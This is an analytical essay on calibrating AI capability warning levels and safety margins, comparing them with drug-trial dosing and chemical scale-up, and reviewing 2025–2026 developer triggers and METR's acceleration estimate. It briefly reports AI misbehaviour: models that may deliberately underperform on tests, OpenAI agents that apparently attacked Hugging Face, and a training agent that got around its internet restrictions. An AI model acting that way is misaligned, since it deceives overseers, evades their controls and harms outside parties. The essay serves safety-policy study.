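The calculation is easiest on a scale where ability grows by regular doublings, as METR's task horizon roughly does. Suppose the horizon doubles every d months and a company needs T months of lead time. The horizon will grow by T / d doublings in that time, so the warning level has to be at least that far below the threshold. The company should add e doublings in case its test underestimated the model. It should also add g doublings for what people may later get out of the same model with better prompts, tools or fine-tuning. The margin in doublings is then

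m = T / d + e + g,

and the warning level is the threshold divided by 2<sup>m</sup>.

The lead time has to cover the wait for the next test, the time to reach a decision and the building work. A company that tests every three months, takes a month to decide and builds for eight months needs 12 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, the warning level is three doublings below the threshold, or one eighth of it. Allowing one more doubling for measurement error and another for elicitation lowers it to one thirty-second. If the horizon doubles every three months, the level falls to one sixty-fourth with the same allowances. The table shows the warning levels for a threshold of one work-month (167 hours), and includes a shorter and a longer lead time.

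| Lead time | Doubling time | Allowances | Margin in doublings | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 months | None | 3 | 21 hours |
| 12 months | 4 months | 1 + 1 | 5 | 5.2 hours |
| 12 months | 3 months | 1 + 1 | 6 | 2.6 hours |
| 2 months | 4 months | 1 + 1 | 2.5 | 30 hours |
| 5 years | 4 months | 1 + 1 | 17 | 5 seconds |

Two months might be enough to set up misuse filters, but Nevo and colleagues estimated that protecting model weights against states would take roughly five years. A warning level set at five-second tasks would be useless, since GPT-4 could already manage tasks of several minutes in 2023. A company that wants to protect its weights against states therefore has to start without waiting for a warning.

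With a safety margin, most forecasting errors only mean that safeguards are ready too early. Suppose the company has chosen a margin of five doublings and a model has just reached the warning level. The next table shows how long the company has before a model crosses the threshold.

| Actual doubling time | Allowances | Time to the threshold | Safeguards ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months (METR's trend since 2019) | Not needed | 32 months | 20 months early |
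| 4 months | Not needed | 20 months | 8 months early |
| 4 months | Both used up | 12 months | On time |
| 3 months | Not needed | 15 months | 3 months early |
| 3 months | Both used up | 9 months | 3 months late |

### Whether one doubling is enough

The allowance for measurement error should cover the gap between a model's estimated ability and the top of the confidence interval. In METR's tests, that gap was about 1.1 doublings for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 and 2.5 doublings for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later. An allowance of one doubling was therefore about right until the models came close to the limit of METR's tests, and then it was too small.

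Elicitation gains are harder to estimate, because few people publish results for the same model before and after an improvement. Some of the newest figures come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), a summary of that model's test results. It includes scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests AI agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands. Two OpenAI models are scored twice, once with standard agent software and once with OpenAI's own software, Codex.

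On METR's curve, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise with the horizon h in proportion to h<sup>k</sup>. A gain in score is therefore worth about

log<sub>2</sub>(odds after / odds before) / k

doublings. A k of 0.8 fits METR's 50 and 80 per cent horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

| Change | Score before | Score after | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
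| GPT-5.2, Codex instead of standard software | 54.0% | 62.2% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex instead of standard software | 64.7% | 77.3% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.9% | 68.5% | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best public software instead of simple software | 33% | 62% | 2.2 |

The last row uses the SWE-bench Verified scores from Pimpale and colleagues. These conversions are rough, since neither benchmark sorts its tasks by how long they take people, and the Codex scores are the developer's own. By these conversions, a margin of one doubling seems just about enough to cover the gain from better software around a recent model. The gain may be larger in cybersecurity. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of cooperating agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of software vulnerabilities. If that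 figure refers to success rates, the gain is at least 2.6 doublings.

Further training can add as much as better software, but the gains vary between abilities. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro and released it about three months after the earlier model. The score rose from 31 to 77 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles but fell from 81.0 to 80.5 per cent on questions about images. Using more computation doesn't always help either. In hacking tests, Google DeepMind found no sign that Deep Think, a mode that uses far more computation on each answer, made the model more capable. A single safety margin for all abilities will therefore be too large for some and too small for others.

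A company also has to avoid counting the same gain twice. METR's trend already includes the improvements developers make between releases, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain belongs in T / d if Google makes it. It belongs in g only if someone else, such as a customer with fine-tuning access or a thief with the weights, could make the same improvement to the older model.

### Whether so low a level picks out dangerous models

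If the company allowed two doublings each for measurement error and elicitation, its margin would be seven doublings at a four-month doubling time, and its warning level would be tasks of about 80 minutes. GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025, and nearly every leading model since has too. GPT-5.2 would have set off even a 5.2-hour warning level in December 2025. At these levels, a warning mostly means that the company has about a year left to get ready, and it does little to identify which model is dangerous.

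That is still useful if the warning only starts preparation. A company builds its security once, so starting 8 or 20 months too early means paying for it sooner and working under stricter rules for longer. If the warning instead stopped training, the company would have to halt nearly every run, which amounts to gating everything, the simple rule that forecasts were supposed to improve on.

A test must also be able to detect a low warning level, which is harder when the ability rises steeply with computation. In the curves that Ruan and colleagues fitted, a model with a sixth of the computation needed to score 50 per cent would score about 31 per cent on the AgentBench tests of AI agents, but only 1.4 per cent on three-digit subtraction. An ordinary test could miss a level that low, because a tester would need about 220 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one success.

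Repeated attempts make a test more likely to detect a capability that a model shows only rarely. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company gives a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each hacking challenge and counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds on 1.4 per cent of attempts would have a 13 per cent chance of solving the challenge with 10 attempts and a 94 per cent chance with 200.

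Setting a warning level higher is another way to make it more selective. Google DeepMind scores models on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, with 1 equal to a good human solution. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, but still below the company's warning level for automating AI research. The tasks take people only hours and cover a small part of AI research, so a model can beat the human solutions without being able to replace a research team. But a higher warning level leaves less time to prepare.

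### Margins that companies have used

Anthropic's 2023 policy is the clearest example of a company setting a numerical safety margin. Its sixfold buffer in effective compute equals 2.6 doublings, or six to nine months of progress at the rate Bengio and colleagues estimate. The policy allowed fourfold growth between tests, which leaves a factor of 1.5, or only six to nine weeks of progress.

Anthropic meant the buffer to cover only the tests, and relied on its promise to pause for the year of security work. Without that promise, a margin would have to provide all the lead time. The five doublings of task horizon in the example amount to about 20 months of progress, or roughly 50 to 300 times as much effective compute. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have treated a buffer of more than sixfold as "overly conservative" and written new tests.

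The same policy made a separate allowance for elicitation by counting a model as dangerous if further post-training costing less than 1 per cent of its training budget could make it so. For a $500 million run, that is less than $5 million. By 2025, Anthropic was leaving a safety margin in case someone modified or stole a model in the months after a test. It acknowledged that estimating such gains in capability was "very difficult given the state of research today".

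Outsiders had trouble working out how far Anthropic's warning level was below the dangerous level. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, points out that the 2023 policy defined the dangerous level of autonomy as a 50 per cent success rate on a type of task. A later test report set the warning level, or "yellow line", at 50 per cent on a suite of five tasks. If those five tasks are as hard as the ones that define the threshold, there is no safety margin. *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* offers only a guess that the yellow line was meant to be at least sixfold below the real threshold.

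Anthropic later set a warning level for AI research based on task length, testing whether a model could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take people two to eight hours. It aimed to have, or nearly have, security against criminals and other non-state attackers by the time a model reached that level. If a task length of one work-month represented the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, the 5.2 hours in the example would fall in the middle of the two-to-eight-hour range.

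### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its warning levels alert thresholds. These are meant to show when a model might reach a critical capability level, the company's term for a capability threshold, before the next full round of tests. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before that round will stay below the critical level too. The company has not published the size of the gap between the two levels.

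In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues report that Google thought a revised version might reach the critical level within a few months and sped up work on safeguards. At the time, a model reached the critical level if it could help with major attacks enough to cut their cost at least tenfold.

By Google's account, the models kept improving without reaching that level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's main hacking test. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025, though in two cases it found an unintended shortcut. It solved none of the 13 harder challenges that Google DeepMind had prepared, each of which simulated an attack from start to finish. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical level. The alert had therefore given Google at least 11 months'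 notice, close to the year it takes to protect model weights.

The episode is the best published evidence that a warning level can work, but it also shows why nobody could have calculated the gap in advance. In eight months, models went from solving half of the old test to solving nearly all of it, but they still solved none of the new one. We can't tell from either score how many doublings separate Gemini 3 Pro from the critical level. Google itself judged that its models had not reached that level, and by then it had changed the level's definition from a tenfold cut in cost to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

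The biology alert shows how a company can change its own safety margin. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set it off in 2025, and at first Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Further analysis persuaded the company that it had not. After Google revised its framework to weigh real-world harm more directly, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did better than its predecessors on some biology tests and no worse on a virology test. There was a reasonable case for the change, given how little AI had helped novices in laboratory trials. But outsiders can't tell whether the company revised its framework because it had a better estimate of the danger or because the revision was convenient. The 2026 framework lets the company update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical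 level.

### What the margin is measured in

The formula works for task horizons because the warning level and the threshold are on the same scale. Most dangers have no such scale. No test result corresponds to half, or an eighth, of the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon. Google DeepMind describes its estimates of harm from chemical and biological weapons as highly uncertain, and it doesn't try to calculate the harm from automated AI research.

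*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests a margin based on the yearly risk a model would pose without safeguards, with one threshold set 100 times lower than the next. If the higher threshold were a risk of one in 10,000, the lower one would be one in a million. This would let a regulator compare hacking risks with biological ones on one scale, but no record of forecasts is nearly large enough to check an estimate of one in a million. Nobody can say whether a margin is large enough without knowing how much risk a company would accept, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that all 12 companies it reviewed scored below 25 per cent on defining this.

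Developers can also define the warning level by a smaller harm instead of a distance. In 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels", which take effect at lower abilities than the critical levels. The one for weapons covers models that create a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Experts may find this easier to judge than a fraction of an ability, but it doesn't show how many months remain before severe harm becomes possible.

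A company can also avoid some of the problem by setting low capability levels that trigger only minor responses. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes such a system for a US government project to build advanced AI. Staff would have to report certain abilities to the project's leaders, auditors and risk monitors, with a "significant buffer" between those abilities and the ones that would pause development. The reporting levels would be very conservative until researchers had better tests. A false alarm would lead only to a report and a meeting, so the reporting level can be far lower than the level for pausing, even if nobody knows exactly how far below the danger it is.

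### Acceleration after the margin is set

A margin gives less time if progress speeds up. A company that wanted a 12-month margin and used METR's trend since 2019 would have set its warning level 1.9 doublings below the threshold. At the pace since 2024, those doublings take about five and a half months. The company can protect itself by assuming a faster pace than it expects, which is why the example also uses a three-month doubling time.

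A company can also revise its warning level. Under its framework, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer inadequate. Revising the level helps only if the company notices the change before its models have passed the new level. Suppose a company has set the warning level at 21 hours, assuming a four-month doubling time and leaving out the allowances. Its best model is at 15 hours when it learns that the horizon now doubles every three months. The model has already passed the correct level, which is now about 10 hours. At the new pace a model will reach the threshold in a little over 10 months, but the safeguards still take 12, so the company would have to hold back training for about seven weeks.

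## What drug trials and chemical plants do when scaling up is dangerous

A company that doubts its forecasts, and therefore any safety margin based on them, might prefer to move forward in small steps and check the result of each. In the same way, drug researchers start human trials with a very small dose and raise it gradually, and chemical engineers enlarge a process in stages. Both fields still rely on prediction, and both have had disasters when the prediction was wrong or missing.

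### Choosing the first dose

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) recommends a standard calculation for a drug's first trial in healthy adults. Researchers start from the highest dose that does animals no significant harm. They convert it to a human dose by body surface area, because larger animals generally tolerate less of a drug per kilogram. They divide a rat's dose per kilogram by 6.2, a monkey's by 3.1 and a dog's by 1.8.

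Suppose a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg) is harmless in both rats and monkeys. The equivalent human dose is about 8 mg/kg based on the rats and 16 mg/kg based on the monkeys. Researchers use the lower figure unless they have reason to think monkeys resemble people more closely for this drug. They then divide it by a safety factor, normally 10, which gives a maximum starting dose of 0.8 mg/kg.

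The FDA calls a safety factor of 10 a "historically accepted value" and leaves any change largely to judgement. It advises a larger factor if harm rises steeply with dose, comes without early signs, is hard to monitor or can't be reversed. It also suggests considering a larger factor if the drug acts on a part of the body that no earlier drug has targeted in people.

### Raising the dose

Most cancer trials then raise the dose by a rule called the 3+3 design, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) compares with newer methods. Researchers treat three patients at one dose, starting them at least seven days apart. If none has a serious side effect in the first cycle of treatment, the next three patients get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of those three is affected. If two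 or more patients at the same dose are affected, the trial stops. The first increase doubles the dose, and later ones shrink to 67, 50, 40 and finally 33 per cent.

For example, the planned doses might be 10, 20, 33, 50 and 70 mg. Nobody has a serious side effect at 10 or 20 mg. At 33 mg, one of three patients does, so three more patients take 33 mg, and none of them has a serious side effect. The researchers go up to 50 mg, where two of three patients have serious side effects, and the trial stops. Depending on how bad the side effects were, the researchers choose 33 or 50 mg for the next trial.

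Researchers learn very little about a dose from three or six patients. The table shows how often the rule would let them raise the dose, for different true risks of a serious side effect.

| True risk at the current dose | Chance that the rule allows a higher dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 3% |

A trial looking for the dose with a 25 per cent risk would therefore exceed it more than half the time. Jaki and colleagues calculate that one affected patient in three is consistent with a true risk of anywhere from 0.8 to 90.6 per cent. They recommend designs that begin with an estimate of how risk rises with dose and update it after each patient or group. These designs, which combine small steps with a forecast, treat about 55 per cent of patients at the best dose, compared with 35 per cent under the 3+3 rule.

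### The TGN1412 trial

In March 2006 six healthy men in London received the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system's T cells. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to treat autoimmune diseases and a type of cancer. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that all six had a severe inflammatory reaction within 90 minutes and were critically ill within 16 hours. All survived.

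TeGenero had been more cautious than the standard calculation required. Sims reconstructs the figures in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, slides on the European Medicines Agency (EMA) website. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg/kg, which converts to 16 mg/kg in people, and a safety factor of 10 would have allowed 1.6 mg/kg. TeGenero used a factor of 160 and gave 0.1 mg/kg.

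Sims, who worked at the drug company AstraZeneca, also estimated that in a human body that dose would occupy about 90 per cent of the receptors the antibody attaches to. For a drug that switches a receptor on, she thought less than 10 per cent might be more appropriate, which meant a dose of about 0.001 mg/kg. To get this lower dose from the monkey result, TeGenero would have needed a safety factor of 16,000. Sims's method starts from the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, while the FDA's starts from the highest dose that seems safe in animals.

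The monkey tests were misleading because monkeys' T cells carry the receptor in a different pattern, according to *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses. Laboratory tests were misleading too. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reported that British government scientists could not reproduce the reaction when they added TGN1412 to blood after the trial. Later that year, *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* reported that researchers did reproduce it when they fixed the antibody in place before exposing human white blood cells to it. AI testers face the same problem with elicitation, since one way of testing a model can miss a capability that another would reveal.

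The short gaps between infusions made the harm worse. Staff began the eight infusions, two of them placebos, 10 minutes apart, so the last began about 70 minutes after the first. The first severe headaches came 50 to 90 minutes after an infusion. *TGN1412* (Attarwala, 2010) reports that the first volunteer was already unwell when staff treated the last. If staff had waited a day between volunteers, probably only one would have become ill.

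A British expert group provisionally concluded that the animal studies had not predicted a safe dose, even though TeGenero had met the formal requirements (PharmaTimes, *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*). For higher-risk drugs, it recommended dosing one person first and waiting to see if they reacted before treating anyone else (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The EMA issued guidelines on first human trials in 2007. For drugs that strongly stimulate the immune system, *Immunocytokines in cancer* now recommends Sims's kind of calculation as the main method, because harm can rise steeply with dose.

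Despite the new rules, a healthy volunteer died in a French trial in 2016. The EMA then revised its guidelines, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The drug was new, but several earlier trials had tested others that block the same enzyme.

### Why a safe flask can become a dangerous reactor

A chemical process can become dangerous simply because the vessel is bigger. Many reactions release heat throughout the mixture, but the heat escapes through the walls. If a vessel becomes ten times as long, wide and high, it holds 1,000 times as much mixture and produces 1,000 times as much heat, but its walls have only 100 times the area. Cooling per litre falls to a tenth. In general, if every dimension grows by a factor of n,

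cooling per litre changes by n<sup>2</sup> / n<sup>3</sup> = 1 / n.

Reactions also speed up as they get hotter. Suppose a mixture releases 10 watts of heat per litre at 100 °C, and that this doubles with every further 10 °C, which is a common rule of thumb. If the walls of a laboratory flask can remove 50 watts per litre, the temperature is easy to keep steady. In a vessel ten times as large in every dimension, the walls can remove only 5 watts per litre, so the mixture warms. It then releases 20 watts per litre at 110 °C and 40 at 120 °C. Engineers call this accelerating rise in temperature a runaway reaction.

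Chemical engineers look for the danger with calorimetry, which measures how much heat a reaction releases and how fast. In one version, they seal a small sample in an insulated cell, which keeps the heat in as a large vessel would if its cooling failed. They can also build a pilot plant of intermediate size to check the cooling and mixing before building the full plant.

T2 Laboratories, a small Florida company that made a petrol additive, scaled up from a one-litre laboratory reactor to one of 2,450 gallons (about 9,300 litres). If the two had the same shape, each litre in the larger reactor had about one twenty-first as much wall area to cool it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes the accident that followed.

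One of the owners had made about 110 test batches in the small reactor, which needed no cooling and never got hotter than 193 °C. At about 199 °C, a second, more violent reaction begins between the sodium in the recipe and the solvent. The Board found this reaction by calorimetry after the accident. The temperature in the sealed test cells rose at 1,300 °C a minute, and the cells burst.

Three of the first ten full-size batches produced unexpected heat. T2 adjusted the recipe each time instead of stopping to find the cause, and told its investors after the eleventh batch that production was a success. At batch 42 it increased the batch size by a third, and the Board found no record of any new analysis. More than 130 batches at the larger size followed without an explosion. During batch 175, on 19 December 2007, the cooling failed and the reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring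 32, 28 of them members of the public.

The long record of successful batches showed only that the process was safe while the cooling worked. A pilot plant would probably have shown T2 that the reactor needed more cooling, but it would not have revealed the second reaction unless the cooling failed there too. Calorimetry would have revealed that reaction from a small sample. T2 could then have set the reactor's rupture disc, which bursts to relieve pressure, to open much earlier. The Board thinks this would probably have prevented the explosion.

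Federal accident-prevention rules did not cover T2's process, partly because it used none of the chemicals on their lists. The Board had earlier found that more than half of the 167 serious reactive-chemical accidents it studied involved chemicals outside these rules. Capability thresholds have the same weakness if they leave out a dangerous ability.

### Testing AI training against the same conditions

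Small steps can keep people safe if danger rises in a known direction, people can observe the effects of one step before taking the next, they can reverse a step, and something measurable changes before serious harm occurs. The steeper the rise in danger, the smaller the steps must be. AI training meets some of these conditions better than drug trials do and others much worse.

Researchers who design dose-escalation trials generally assume that a higher dose is at least as risky as a lower one. The equivalent assumption for AI, that a larger model is at least as risky as a smaller one, is reasonable overall because loss falls and average ability rises when developers scale up the same training recipe. It can fail for a single skill, as it did on the hindsight-neglect test.

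A new training method is also more like a new drug than a higher dose of an old one. A company may therefore learn something from gradual increases within one training run, but its history of safe models is weaker evidence about the first model trained in a new way. As the French volunteer's death showed, experience with similar products can be falsely reassuring.

AI testers can collect far more data at each step than doctors can, so they have a better chance of seeing warning signs. If a model does something dangerous in 1 per cent of attempts, testers have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in 300 attempts. A trial with three patients would have a 3 per cent chance of showing an equally rare side effect. Testers can also measure partial progress on some abilities, as in AISI's simulated network attack.

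For other dangers, such as help with weapons, testers have only indirect measures. A model may also deliberately do badly on a test. This seriously limits the comparison with drug trials, where warning signs can be hard to see but aren't deliberately hidden by the thing being tested.

On Ruan and colleagues' steep curve for subtraction, Anthropic's old fourfold interval between tests would take a model's score from 10 per cent to about 75 per cent. An increase of a third, like the later steps in a cancer trial, would take it only to about 18 per cent. But at the growth rate Bengio and colleagues estimate, testing after every increase of a third would require 8 to 12 rounds a year, or one every four to six weeks. Anthropic allowed about a month for a full assessment, so its testers would be working almost continuously.

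**Time to observe.** A pause helps only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, passed animal tests and a pilot study of two to four weeks in 43 patients. Attarwala reports that in a longer trial in 1993, the first patient developed severe liver damage in the thirteenth week. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients fell seriously ill. Five of them died and two survived only with liver transplants.

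AI models can also have delayed effects, as people find better ways to use them. Amodei's proposed waiting period resembles the pause after the first volunteer in a drug trial. But a 90-day wait would have ended the same week the first victim of the drug fialuridine fell ill.

**Reversibility.** If a test goes badly, a company can return to an earlier checkpoint, which is much easier than removing a drug from a patient's blood. But it can't take back stolen or published weights, or undo an attack by a model that has escaped. These harms make a training run more like T2's reactor than a drug trial, because the people harmed may be outsiders who never agreed to the risk.

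Testing in small steps reduces how far ahead a company must forecast to decide whether to continue a run, but not how far ahead it must forecast to decide when to start building its security. If protecting the weights takes a year and the company tests after every increase of a third, it must still forecast 8 to 12 steps ahead.

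## How forecasts have worked as triggers since 2023

Since late 2023, AI developers have had if-then commitments, similar to a drug trial's stopping rules. The clearest tests of these commitments came in 2025 and 2026. Several times, a developer acted before anyone had shown that its model was dangerous. But the warnings came only weeks or months ahead, and the developer usually released the model with extra safeguards.

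### Biological weapons in 2025

In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned of a substantial probability that its next model would need AI Safety Level 3, the stricter safeguards in its policy. On 22 May, it released Claude Opus 4 under those safeguards. Filters checked conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and limits on outgoing data made the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could guide a novice through making such a weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could do so.

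Three months may not have been enough for all the security work. About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders.

OpenAI gave a similar warning in June 2025, saying it expected its coming models to reach its High level in biology, at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Four weeks later it released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level. OpenAI had been preparing for more than four weeks, since it had judged in February that its models were close.

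Nobody has established whether either model crossed its threshold. In the later laboratory trial, mid-2025 models made no significant difference to what novices completed, which suggests that both alarms were early. If so, they did little damage. Both companies still sold their models, and the alarms probably mainly affected users whose harmless questions about biology set off a filter. By the cost-loss rule, a false alarm that does so little damage is worth accepting even when a crossing is unlikely.

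### OpenAI's cybersecurity levels

In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from its High level to its Critical level in about seven months. In December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach High. Eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated the model as High, again as a precaution.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. OpenAI used the pause to harden its research environments and monitor more of its work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical, and two days later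 it began a limited release, reserving the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers.

This pause is the best example so far of a developer stopping work because of what a model might be able to do. OpenAI later judged that the warning about Astra was right. But the company had learned on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it attributed the pause to the growing risks of developing and testing models internally. It might have paused after the attack even without the warning.

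OpenAI based its later restrictions on what it had observed. In September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused work in which its most capable models used tools. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests.

| Case | Warning | Lead time | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | February 2025: the next model may need stricter safeguards | 3 months | Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | Released; nobody confirmed a crossing |
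| OpenAI, biology | June 2025: coming models will reach High | 4 weeks | High-level safeguards for ChatGPT agent | Released; nobody confirmed a crossing |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | December 2025: any new model could reach High | 8 weeks | High-level safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Released; nobody confirmed a crossing |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | 7 August 2026: cannot rule out Critical | 25 days | Pauses in training and internal work | Classed as Critical; limited release |

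A lead time of 25 days or three months is enough to set up misuse filters, but not to complete the year-long programme that protects model weights from criminals. Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks gave much more notice, at least 11 months. None of these warnings came with a numerical probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. The developers also decided for themselves whether a model had crossed a threshold.

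### A weaker promise to pause

When Anthropic could not rule out danger in May 2025, its policy required it to add safeguards, and to pause if it could not put them in place. Version 3 of the policy removed the requirement to pause in February 2026.

Anthropic weakened its promise in the same month that it reported increasing difficulty in ruling out its threshold for automated AI research. The timing doesn't show that one caused the other, but the promise was weaker by the time the threshold came near.

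In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) explains that the threshold covers two situations. In one, a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company does not think is close. In the other, Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of its models' usual pace of improvement. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to speed up progress further. Because an expected doubling counts, a forecast alone can meet the threshold.

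### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments several times in 2026. In March, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly in its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight.

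METR's May review of the case on automated research was much more critical. Anthropic had argued in a February report that there was very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

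METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the necessary research and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. But METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it alone, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic six months later.

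The review was also out of date when it appeared. METR noted in an updated version that the conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already built. Anyone using the review to decide whether to train the next model would have relied on evidence about an older one.

### The November estimate

METR had far more access for its next assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

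METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data include three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz points out that without these models, the whole change could be a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived.

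METR estimated that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Rodriguez explains the rest of METR's reasoning in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the faster progress, but METR thought these could not explain why it had lasted. The faster progress also began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

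That figure is a judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord offered the strongest public objection. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord calculated that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic calculated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a trend rising 13.6 points a year, which put it about five months ahead. A jump of that size has a large effect on a trend measured over only one year.

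METR got 1.4 with a different method, which included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, or that it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks. With other methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark trend was only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted, not the main part. This may be true, but outsiders can't check it.

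Ball, who now works at OpenAI, described two other doubts in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Some sceptics thought the public report was not rigorous enough, partly because of the redactions. Others noted that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing faster than its models' abilities. METR's finding about training computation addresses only part of the second doubt, because a company also uses chips for experiments and to run the AI agents that help its researchers.

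### Earlier forecasts of the speed-up

Most people who forecast the acceleration underestimated it. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. They had reasoned that research brings diminishing returns and that progress depends heavily on adding computation, so other inputs would have to grow enormously to produce a large speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and has since said he was seriously wrong.

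*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that ends with AI out of human control, put a speed-up of this size in early 2027. By METR's estimate, the speed-up came a few months earlier than that, even though many readers considered the scenario extreme.

| Forecast or estimate | Speed-up | Compared with METR's 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | About double in early 2027 | A few months late |
| METR's team, before the assessment | Nothing substantial | Too low |
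| Greenblatt, for 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 | Below the 95 per cent interval |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 | Consistent |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 | Consistent |

If Ord is right, Greenblatt's forecast was only slightly too low. METR's staff also said they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3.

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains than these. In a June 2026 essay on AI building AI, Anthropic found that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In informal polls that METR cites, people using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI.

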